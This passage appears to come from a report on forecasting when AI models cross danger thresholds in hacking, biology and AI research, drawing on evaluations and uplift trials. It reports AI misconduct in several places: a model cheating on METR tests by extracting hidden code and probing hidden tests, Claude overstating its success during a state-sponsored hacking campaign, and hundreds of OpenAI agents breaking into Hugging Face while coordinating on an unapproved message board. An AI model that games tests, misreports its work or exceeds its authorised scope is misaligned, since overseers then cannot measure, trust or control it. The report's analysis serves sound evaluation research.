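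The lag is how long open-weight developers took to reach the level of late 2025 and early 2026. AISI cautions that it doesn't predict whether they will match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July, is an early test of how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed "The Last Ones", a simulated cyberattack, in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after the first closed models did. They also tested it on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Open-weight models therefore caught up in about three months if one completed attack is enough to count, but they haven't yet caught up on browser attacks.

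Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights under a licence that permits modification and redistribution, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. An open-weight model that is below a threshold at release can cross it later, when somebody trains it further or builds a better scaffold. The developer can't withdraw the copies or monitor their use. Because this extra training is cheap, a fairly small group could push a model over the threshold.

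Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. One attempt at "The Last Ones" with 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, so many cheap attempts might still fail. But on easier tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. So for attacks on many poorly defended targets, a weaker open-weight model may be the more relevant system.

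### Which runs count?

People who agree on which system to judge may still disagree about which of its successes to count. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

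METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways. The last column uses the 160-hour threshold and four-month doubling time from earlier examples.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval | Months until crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | about 15 |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | about 5 |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given | already crossed |

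METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheated. This makes the estimated time horizon too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving those runs out makes the estimate too high if the model cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't solve, because it removes likely failures. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting the runs as successes treats exploiting flaws in the test as evidence of skill at the task.

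METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other test scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, it judged that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. That judgment best fits the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos.

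How to count runs in which the model cheated depends partly on the threshold. For AI research, a developer gains nothing from a model that fakes its results, so it makes sense to count cheating as failure. For hacking, a forecaster should look at how the model cheated before discarding those runs, because criminals don't care whether a task's instructions forbid a method, and extracting hidden code is close to the skill being measured. However, exploiting a bug in a test is usually easier than breaking into a well-defended company.

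METR also believes that cheating rates depend on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. Clearer instructions could therefore change the measured horizon without changing the model's ability.

### When a forecaster and a policymaker mean different systems

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January, and the model is above a hacking threshold when its safeguards are off. The company releases it on 1 April with safeguards that work. An open-weight model matches it 4 to 7 months later, between 1 August and 1 November.

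A forecaster who predicted January, meaning the trained model, was right. But a policymaker who thought the forecast was about downloadable tools will have seen nothing happen by the summer and may conclude that it was wrong. The reverse misunderstanding is more dangerous. If the forecaster predicts August, meaning open-weight models, a policymaker who uses that date to plan protection against theft will leave the company's model exposed for seven months.

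Better tests wouldn't prevent either mistake, because the forecaster's date is correct for the system the forecaster had in mind. The misunderstanding can also make forecasters seem to disagree when they don't. One may give an 80% chance of a crossing by June, meaning by any trained model, and another 20%, meaning by an open-weight model, even though they agree on the probability of each event. Averaging their answers gives 50%, which is neither forecaster's probability for either event.

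Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by giving a separate probability for each system and stating which safeguards and scaffold it has and how cheating is treated. They can then check the probabilities for consistency. If the test is the same, the chance that some trained model crosses the threshold by June can't be lower than the chance that an open-weight model does, since every open-weight model is a trained model.

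## Do tests overstate or understate real-world danger?

Tests can overstate or understate real-world danger, and which is more likely depends on the field and on who would use the AI. In biology, question-and-answer tests have overstated how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory. Hacking tests usually leave out defenders, so they tend to overstate the threat to well-protected targets. In AI research, tests overstate what models can do alone but may miss how much faster people work with AI.

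Nearly all the tests behind threshold forecasts are proxy tests, which measure something easier to assess than the harm itself. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone start an epidemic, so testers ask it virology questions. A forecaster who relies on such a test assumes that a higher score means more real-world ability and that the same score always means the same danger.

Suppose a forecast sets the danger threshold at a time horizon of 160 hours, but a model that reaches 160 hours in tests can handle only 40-hour tasks in real work. Models then need two more doublings to become dangerous, so at a four-month doubling time the forecast is eight months too early. If the test instead understates real ability by the same factor, the forecast is eight months too late.

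### What a test leaves out

Tests overstate danger when they leave out real-world obstacles. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that test tasks are usually well defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work, a task often depends on other people and tasks, the goal can change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether somebody did it well. A person trying to make a biological weapon also needs steady hands, materials and a working laboratory, and a hacker has to get past people trying to stop the attack.

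Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers sometimes tune models to tests in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real use. If they do this more over time, scores will rise faster than real ability, and the doubling time will look shorter than it is.

Tests understate danger when they leave out routes to harm, such as a method of attack that the testers didn't check. Tests may also limit how much work a model can do, as AISI's token limit did. Most tests measure a model working alone, although a person can supply the judgement that the model lacks and let it do the rest.

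Pairing a person with a model doesn't always improve performance. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects with and without early-2025 AI tools. They took 19% longer with the tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a person with a model will do better than either alone, or trust people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

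### Virology questions and laboratory work

OpenAI's o3 matched top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025, far earlier than experts had forecast. Two months later, Active Site gave novices access to o3 and other leading models in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

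The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours each. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were in biology-related fields. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 used only the internet, and 77 used the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI.

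Participants worked alone on five tasks. The three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) modelled the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, so they couldn't pick a more favourable one afterwards.

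| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Same task, participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The difference in the second narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The difference in the third is significant, but it covers only people who kept attending. They may differ from those who dropped out, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of everyone.

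Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. AI seems to have helped novices start and make progress, even if it didn't help more of them finish within eight weeks.

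The trial rules out some large effects. Of the 77 novices who used these models, 4 succeeded, so the true success rate for such novices probably lies between about 1% and 13%. The median forecast of 27% was clearly too high. Hong and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to multiply success on a typical laboratory task by more than about 2.6.

The trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, but it doesn't rule out that AI doubled the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and both groups fell far short of those rates. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A forecaster who reads "no significant difference" as "no uplift" may therefore predict that AI will cross the danger threshold later than it does.

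### Why good answers didn't become good lab work

Hong and colleagues suggest that virology tests reflect how experts use models rather than how novices do. Experts write the questions in technical language, and they can spot a bad answer and ask a better follow-up, which novices often can't do. When participants had to choose DNA fragments, the models frequently gave them wrong sequences and materials, and participants using AI were no more likely than those using the internet to ask for the right ones.

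Novices may also have used the models badly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, and participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. So a virology test may be a fair guide to how much AI helps trained virologists but not to how much it helps beginners.

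A second experiment separates the difficulty of using AI from the difficulty of hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, but AI models working alone often beat the novices using them.

| Test | Who does the work | Result |
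|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | AI alone | o3 matched top virologists |
| Biology tasks on a computer | Novices with AI | 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Laboratory tasks | Novices with AI | about 1.4 times as likely to succeed (interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

Novices' measured benefit from using the models was much smaller in the lab than on a computer. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their ratios aren't strictly comparable, but the intervals don't overlap. Some of the models' ability is probably lost when a novice asks the questions, and more when the novice has to carry out the answers.

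The laboratory trial is also a proxy for a real attack. Participants had a working laboratory and materials, some steps were simplified, and nobody had to combine the steps into one project. These conditions make success easier than it would be for a real attacker. But an attacker could spend more than eight weeks, learn to use AI properly or build special tools around it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models, so the trial is a year out of date.

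### Practice networks and real attacks

"The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, has no security staff trying to throw the model out. The later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack there in six of ten attempts. If defenders of an otherwise identical real network had a fixed chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, the success rate could be much lower, because the attack would have to get past them 32 times.

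| Chance that defenders stop the attack at each step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 2% | 31% |
| 10% | 2% |

Nobody knows which row is realistic, and a careful attacker would take fewer noticeable steps. But a model that looks very dangerous on the practice network might almost never succeed against alert defenders. That possibility matters most for thresholds like OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns well-defended systems.

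A score on one practice network can understate the real risk, because attackers can try many companies and look for the one with the weakest defences. Even at a 2% success rate per company, attacking 30 similar companies gives about a 45% chance of getting into at least one.

Documented attacks involve real defences. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Claude's output also overstated its success, for example by including login details that didn't work. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

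In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They got past a real company's defences and coordinated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. A test of one agent on a practice network can't show what hundreds of cooperating agents would do.

Forecasters can use documented attacks as a lower bound on what AI can do, but they can't calculate a success rate from them to compare with the rate on a practice network. This is because attempts that fail quietly rarely become public, victims may not know that AI was involved, and developers can report only the misuse they notice.

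The 2025 attack is also hard to judge against a threshold for autonomous hacking. Humans chose the targets and made the main decisions, so testing models without human help would miss some of the danger. But if the threshold requires that no human be involved, as one criterion for Critical does, the attack is evidence that models in late 2025 still needed help.

### Judgement in AI research

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on research tasks that require judgement. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by models to be useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Developers can't easily train models for such work because reinforcement learning needs a quick, clear signal of success, and it can take months to learn whether a research direction was good.

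A forecaster who assumes that a model's horizon on checkable tasks applies to all research will predict fully automated research too early. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that the models were weak on open-ended work.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues more broadly that time horizons overstate how well AI does real work. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how often AI completes tasks that their own researchers give it. He finds an 80% time horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and tool failures. Converting benchmark scores to METR's scale gives horizons 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

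A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. Some of it arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam reports an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers are specialists in their own work, so a task that takes them 16 minutes might count as 160 minutes on METR's scale. That would leave a gap of about 3.3-fold, or seven months.

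*AI 2027* had also warned that task lengths on METR's scale might differ greatly from real-world ones. Naam accepts that rapid exponential growth would soon make up for even a hundredfold gap. That would take about seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months each. His case therefore depends less on the size of the gap than on his claim that it is growing.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who argued that exponential growth on METR's measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index and RE-Bench points to very short timelines. ErnestScribbler's check of METR's data supports Naam on the length of the time horizons, which shift a lot with different estimates of human working time, but not on how fast they grow, because the doubling time barely changes. The check tests only how METR timed its tasks, so it can't show whether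 real research would give the same doubling time.

### Two success rates, two trends

OpenAI's own figures give a more mixed answer on the pace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed research tasks without help.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups, we can use METR's success curve to convert these percentages into time horizons. The 50% horizon then rises from about 51 minutes in March to about 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of 19 months.

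The 80% figures are less reliable because they require extrapolating the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the table. But they support Naam's claim that real-world progress at 80% success has been slow, while the 50% figures show progress nearly as fast as METR found in its tests. Both trends can be right if agents have become much better at long tasks but still fail short ones for reasons largely unrelated to length. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work fits this explanation. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

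Models would reach a 160-hour horizon in about two and a half years if the trend at a 50% success rate continued, but in about 14 years if the trend at 80% did. Neither is a good prediction, because each trend is based on only two points in time. A forecaster should decide which success rate the threshold requires before choosing a trend.

For AI research, a 50% success rate may be enough, since a researcher can check an agent's work and try again. OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on agents. In October, the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices, and in a survey the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. The survey shows that researchers value the agents, but they may misjudge how much the agents help, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

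Measuring how much AI helps developers has become harder. METR reported in February 2026 that developers in its follow-up study had left some tasks out of the study because they expected AI to speed them up. Omitting the tasks where AI helps most makes the measured benefit too small. Many developers also run several agents at once, so timing one task at a time no longer shows how much work they get done.

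Anthropic's threshold depends on the pace of progress and doesn't require models to work alone. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI mainly assists them and makes few fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae. Yet METR attributes most of the company's acceleration to AI. A forecaster who waited for models to complete month-long projects alone could miss the threshold.

METR's estimate of that acceleration may be too high because it comes from tests with clear answers, or too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. Most of the key evidence is redacted, so outsiders can't tell which is more likely. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of rapid AI takeoff who thinks the report "is missing too much". Cotra accepts the report's conclusion but also wants much more concrete evidence.

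### Which way the bias runs, and what to do when nobody knows

The evidence is best where someone has measured the proxy and the real activity separately.

| What the forecast is about | Likely error in common tests | Effect on the forecast | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices doing laboratory work | Overstate | Too early | Moderate: one careful trial with older models and few successes |
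| Trained biologists using AI | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
| Attacks on well-defended networks | Overstate | Too early | Weak: defenders are clearly missing, but nobody knows how much that matters |
| Attacks on many poorly defended targets | Perhaps understate | Perhaps too late | Weak: real cases, but no count of failures |
| AI doing research alone | Overstate | Too early | Moderate: company data and METR's judgement tasks agree |
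| AI speeding up human researchers | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: surveys and redacted evidence |

A forecaster can easily correct for a known bias. In the example from the first section, a 4-hour horizon and a four-month doubling time put a 160-hour threshold about 21 months away. If the test overstates real ability fourfold, the forecaster adds two doublings and predicts about 29 months.

If the test is equally likely to overstate or understate ability fourfold, the correct forecast is either 13 months or 29. A forecast of 21 months misses by eight months either way. A forecast of 13 months is right half the time and 16 months too early the other half, so its average miss is also eight months. No forecast between 13 and 29 months has a smaller average miss. A developer that fears being late should prepare for 13 months, but there is an even chance its safeguards will be ready 16 months before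 it needs them.

Testing more models on the same test makes the estimate of the test score more precise, but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how that score relates to real ability. Even a rough measurement of that relationship would help a lot. If an experiment showed only that the test overstates ability by two to eight times, the threshold would be 25 to 33 months away, and a forecast of 29 months would be off by at most four. For hacking, testers could get this kind of information by running the same models on the same practice network with and without defenders.

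## How old is the evidence by the time an uplift study reports?

When an uplift study comes out, the models it tested are usually between four months and a year old. At a four-month doubling time, leading models have advanced by one to three doublings over that period. A forecaster who treats the result as describing current models will therefore tend to predict the danger too late.

### Where the time goes

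Active Site's laboratory trial is the best example because its researchers gave dates for the main stages. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors says the preparation included designing and piloting the laboratory tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting 153 novices. The project took a team of four more than a year. The experiment ran for eight weeks, until 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results 180 days later, on 18 February 2026.

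The gap between the last session and publication was three times as long as the experiment. Some steps before publication protect the result or the public. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts had to authorise publication, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed forecasters twice, three months apart, before and after they learned the result.

The team gave participants the leading models of late June 2025, so the months of preparation didn't make the evidence older. Preparation mainly determines how soon anyone can repeat the trial.

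A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows that changing the model can matter even during preparation. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a human protein. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could handle audio and video often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The researchers switched to OpenAI's o1, and the problem seemed to go away. Three of the five people with o1 completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet, but the groups were too small to show an effect.

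### Counting the doublings missed

The age of the evidence is the time from the release of the tested model to the publication of the study. Dividing it by the doubling time gives the number of doublings missed:

$$\text{doublings missed} = \frac{\text{publication date} - \text{model release date}}{\text{doubling time}}$$

The table applies this to the two laboratory studies and to METR's first trial with programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Hong and colleagues tested many models, so the table includes an older one and a newer one.

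| Study | Model and release | Published | Age | Missed at 4 months per doubling | Missed at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | July 2025 | 4.5 months | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-5, August 2025 | February 2026 | 6.4 months | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Hong and colleagues | o3, April 2025 | February 2026 | 10 months | 2.5 | 1.4 |
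| Romero-Severson and colleagues | o1, December 2024 | December 2025 | 12 months | 3.1 | 1.8 |

The row for GPT-5 understates the age of the laboratory trial's evidence, because participants had that model only for about the last 12 of 39 sessions. Counted from the middle of the trial, the evidence was about seven months old, or 1.7 doublings at the faster pace.

METR's time horizons suggest that these numbers are realistic for software. When the laboratory results came out, the leading model was Claude Opus 4.6. Its published horizon of 12 hours was about six times as long as o3's, or 2.6 doublings, which is close to the 2.5 in the table. But nobody has shown that AI's help in a laboratory grows at the same pace, so for biology the calculation measures how far the models have advanced, not how much uplift has grown.

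Evidence also keeps ageing after publication until a newer study replaces it. In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights described a trial by the research organisation RAND as the closest earlier work to their own. They note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) that RAND had tested models "as of summer 2023". (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Three years is nine doublings at four months each, or about five at seven months.

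### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR's two trials with programmers show how quickly a result can go out of date, and why it can be hard to update. In the first, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each, and they took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning experts 38%. Becker and colleagues, who reported the trial, warned that the result didn't mean future models would fail to speed up the same developers.

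METR began a larger trial in August 2025. By the time of METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, about 40 developers had completed around 300 tasks. On 24 February 2026, METR (2026) published data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
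| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Anyone who still relied on the first result in early 2026 was probably wrong even about the direction of the effect. The second trial can't confirm this, though, because both of its intervals include zero and METR considers the data unreliable.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI, and another avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take the developer 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder, but it thinks the main cause was that developers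 expected more from AI.

Suppose AI halves the time for 40 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, AI halves the time for only 20 of the 80 tasks left in the trial, and the measured saving is 12.5%. As AI improves, developers have more reason to withhold such tasks, so this error is likely to grow. Forecasts based on the trial would then give dates that are too late, even if METR published the results immediately.

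The same problem could arise in biology. In Active Site's trial, firewalls blocked AI in the internet-only group, and only 4 of its 76 members reported occasionally using AI for help. Keeping AI use that low may be harder in later trials, when people are more used to relying on AI.

### How an old null result misleads

When a study gives a starting level, a forecaster can easily correct for the age of the evidence by counting from the release of the model tested. In the first section's original example, models cross the threshold about 21 months after that release. If the study comes out ten months after the release and the forecaster counts from publication, the forecast is ten months too late. The error equals the age of the evidence whatever the doubling time is.

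A null result, meaning that a study found no significant effect, gives no starting level for a forecast. It also doesn't show that AI will never help novices, because success on a long project can stay low for some time and then rise quickly. This can happen when a novice has to get ten steps right in a row and relies on AI for each one.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing |
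|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

If 6.6% of people finish without AI, as in Active Site's internet-only group, a small trial would probably find no significant benefit in the first two rows and a large benefit in the last two. Real steps aren't independent, and people can retry them, so the rise could be more gradual. Still, a null result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about when the benefit will appear.

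Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of their 77 forecasters again after revealing the trial's results. On the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Some reduction makes sense if the trial showed that laboratory skill is a bigger barrier than people had thought, but it would be a mistake if forecasters were treating the models of 2025 as a guide to those of 2028. They forecast 7% success in a 2026 repeat, which suggests that they expected slow progress, but only a repeat of the trial can show whether they were right.

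Delays in publishing add to delays in detection. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model testers who judge an AI by the most dangerous ability that any test has detected. If tests detect danger at a constant rate $r$, the chance that testers have noticed a crossing once models are $x$ units of progress past the threshold is

$$1 - e^{-rx}$$

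If progress is measured in doublings and $r = 1$, testers have a 63% chance of noticing the crossing within one doubling and an 86% chance within two. If no test covers the first doubling past the threshold, those chances fall to zero and 63%, so the gap delays detection by a full doubling. If each doubling takes four months and publication adds a seven-month delay, the public would learn of the crossing 11 months later than it would have with complete tests and immediate publication.

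### Slow trials as a check on fast tests

Defenders of slow trials can argue that a trial is useful even if it doesn't cover the newest model, because it shows how well quick tests predict real help, and testers can run those tests on every new model. The senior author who wrote for METR proposes large trials about twice a year for this reason, with companies still running quick tests on each model in between. If trial results are seven months old when they come out and a new trial appears every six months, the newest results will always be 7 to 13 months old, so forecasters would need quick tests for anything more recent.

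This reply is sound in principle, but one trial gives only one point on the curve that relates test scores to laboratory success. A repeat with models three doublings stronger might find that 15 of 77 novices succeeded with AI, up from 4 of 77. A straight line through the odds of success (successes per failure, on a logarithmic scale) would then predict a 39% success rate for models two doublings further on. But with so few successes, the 95% interval would run from about 17% to 67%. Testing whether the line is straight would take a third trial.

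The relationship can also change if people learn to use AI better or companies build tools that make the same model more useful in a laboratory. Quick tests also become less useful over time, because leading models beat most biology benchmarks within months. The proposal is also limited for open-weight models, as its author accepts. If a later trial finds danger, a developer can tighten the safeguards on a closed model but can't recall an open-weight one.

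### Faster designs and what they cost

Active Site could have shortened the delay most by publishing sooner, which would have required no change to the experiment. If the researchers had published two months after the last session, the evidence would have been three months old instead of seven, counted from the middle of the trial. They could also give developers and governments the results privately while they prepare the public version.

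Reporting results while a trial is still running would save more time, but it raises the risk of a false alarm. If researchers check for an effect five times during a trial and apply the usual 5% standard each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. They can prevent this increase by setting a stricter standard for each check, but they then need somewhat more participants. An early null result would also be even weaker evidence than a final one. METR's progress report avoided these problems by giving the numbers of developers and tasks but no estimate of the effect.

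Adding new models to a running trial is cheap because most of a trial's costs are fixed. Active Site did this with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. But the result then comes from a mixture of models, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats model updates during a study as a threat to the study's validity and recommends keeping the version fixed. Researchers could instead assign a separate group to each model, but splitting 150 people into four groups instead of two increases the margin of error for each comparison with the internet-only group by about 40%.

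The same guidelines recommend a stricter significance level for new claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting a real effect then takes about 70% more participants, which makes a trial slower or more expensive.

A continuous trial, which the METR post also suggests, would keep recruiting novices and give each new group the latest models. With 25 new participants a month, recruiting 150 would take six months, and by then developers would probably have replaced the models the first group used. Researchers would learn how much the leading models of each period helped, but not much about any single model.

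A standing pool of volunteers who have already agreed to take part and completed safety training would shorten recruitment. But the pool would need constant refilling, because after eight weeks in a laboratory a volunteer is no longer a novice and can't serve again. The METR post's author thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials well, and that money matters less. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* commits the organisation to repeating the study, but says that keeping pace with AI will take sustained resources. RAND researchers who interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift studies found similar needs. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*,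 list shared libraries of standard tasks and testing systems that keep track of versions among the emerging solutions.

Shorter tasks are the most direct way to get results before a model's release. Gupta and colleagues had three groups of people without expertise write attack plans. One group worked for a day with a model, another worked for a day without it, and the third planned without it on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second. Experts who didn't know which group had written each plan graded them. The researchers confirmed a material benefit only for radiological weapons, and Amazon used the findings in its decisions about safeguards and release.

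The public still had to wait for the paper, but the developer had the evidence when it needed it. The drawback is that a written plan is a weaker proxy than laboratory work. Models' strong results on written biology tests didn't fully carry over to novices' work in Active Site's laboratory, so a quick planning study can provide current evidence about an easier task.

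## Does the danger level move as defences and attackers change?

The level of ability at which an AI system becomes dangerous changes, because the harm depends on what defenders do and who can afford to run the model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, the median expert put the annual risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus. With safeguards, the estimate fell to 0.4% for the same AI ability. Forecasters who treat the danger level as fixed will predict the crossing too early when defences are improving and too late when attackers are gaining ground.

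### The formula with a moving threshold

The formula in the first section assumes a fixed threshold. If the threshold moves, what matters is how fast the gap between it and today's models closes. Let $G$ be the gap in doublings, $r$ the number of doublings models gain per year, and $m$ the number of doublings per year by which the threshold rises (negative if it falls). The time to crossing in months is

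$$t = 12 \times \frac{G}{r-m}$$

Suppose the gap is 4 doublings and models gain 3 a year.

| Threshold | Doublings closed per year | Months until crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 3 | 16 |
| Rises 1 doubling a year | 2 | 24 |
| Falls 1 doubling a year | 4 | 12 |
| Rises 2 doublings a year | 1 | 48 |
| Rises 3 doublings a year | 0 | never |

Improving defences delay the date when AI crosses the danger threshold by more than defences weakening at the same rate bring it forward. If a forecaster thinks the threshold is equally likely to rise or fall by one doubling a year, the average crossing date is 18 months away, two months later than with a fixed threshold.

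Defences often improve in steps, for example when a law takes effect. Suppose the gap is only 2 doublings, so models reach the threshold after 8 months, and a law raises the threshold by one doubling in month 11. Models are then 2.75 doublings above today's level, which puts them back below the new threshold of 3 doublings until they cross it in month 12. If the law had taken effect by month 8, models would have first crossed the threshold in month 12.

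### Safeguards in biology

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to assume that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and then to assume that two measures were in place. Under the first, AI companies would have to keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Under the second, major economies would require companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen their customers and orders.

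In the 50% scenario, AI added 0.95 percentage points to the median baseline risk of 0.3%, and the safeguards removed about nine-tenths of that increase, leaving a risk of about 0.4%. Risk also fell close to the baseline in the 10% scenario. These figures are opinions about a rare event, from a group that badly misjudged when AI would match virologists. The 0.4% estimate also assumes both measures are in place, so it doesn't apply to a country that adopts only one.

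In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasters predicted that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. They apparently expected other obstacles to keep much of the extra ability from increasing the risk.

### How far DNA screening has come

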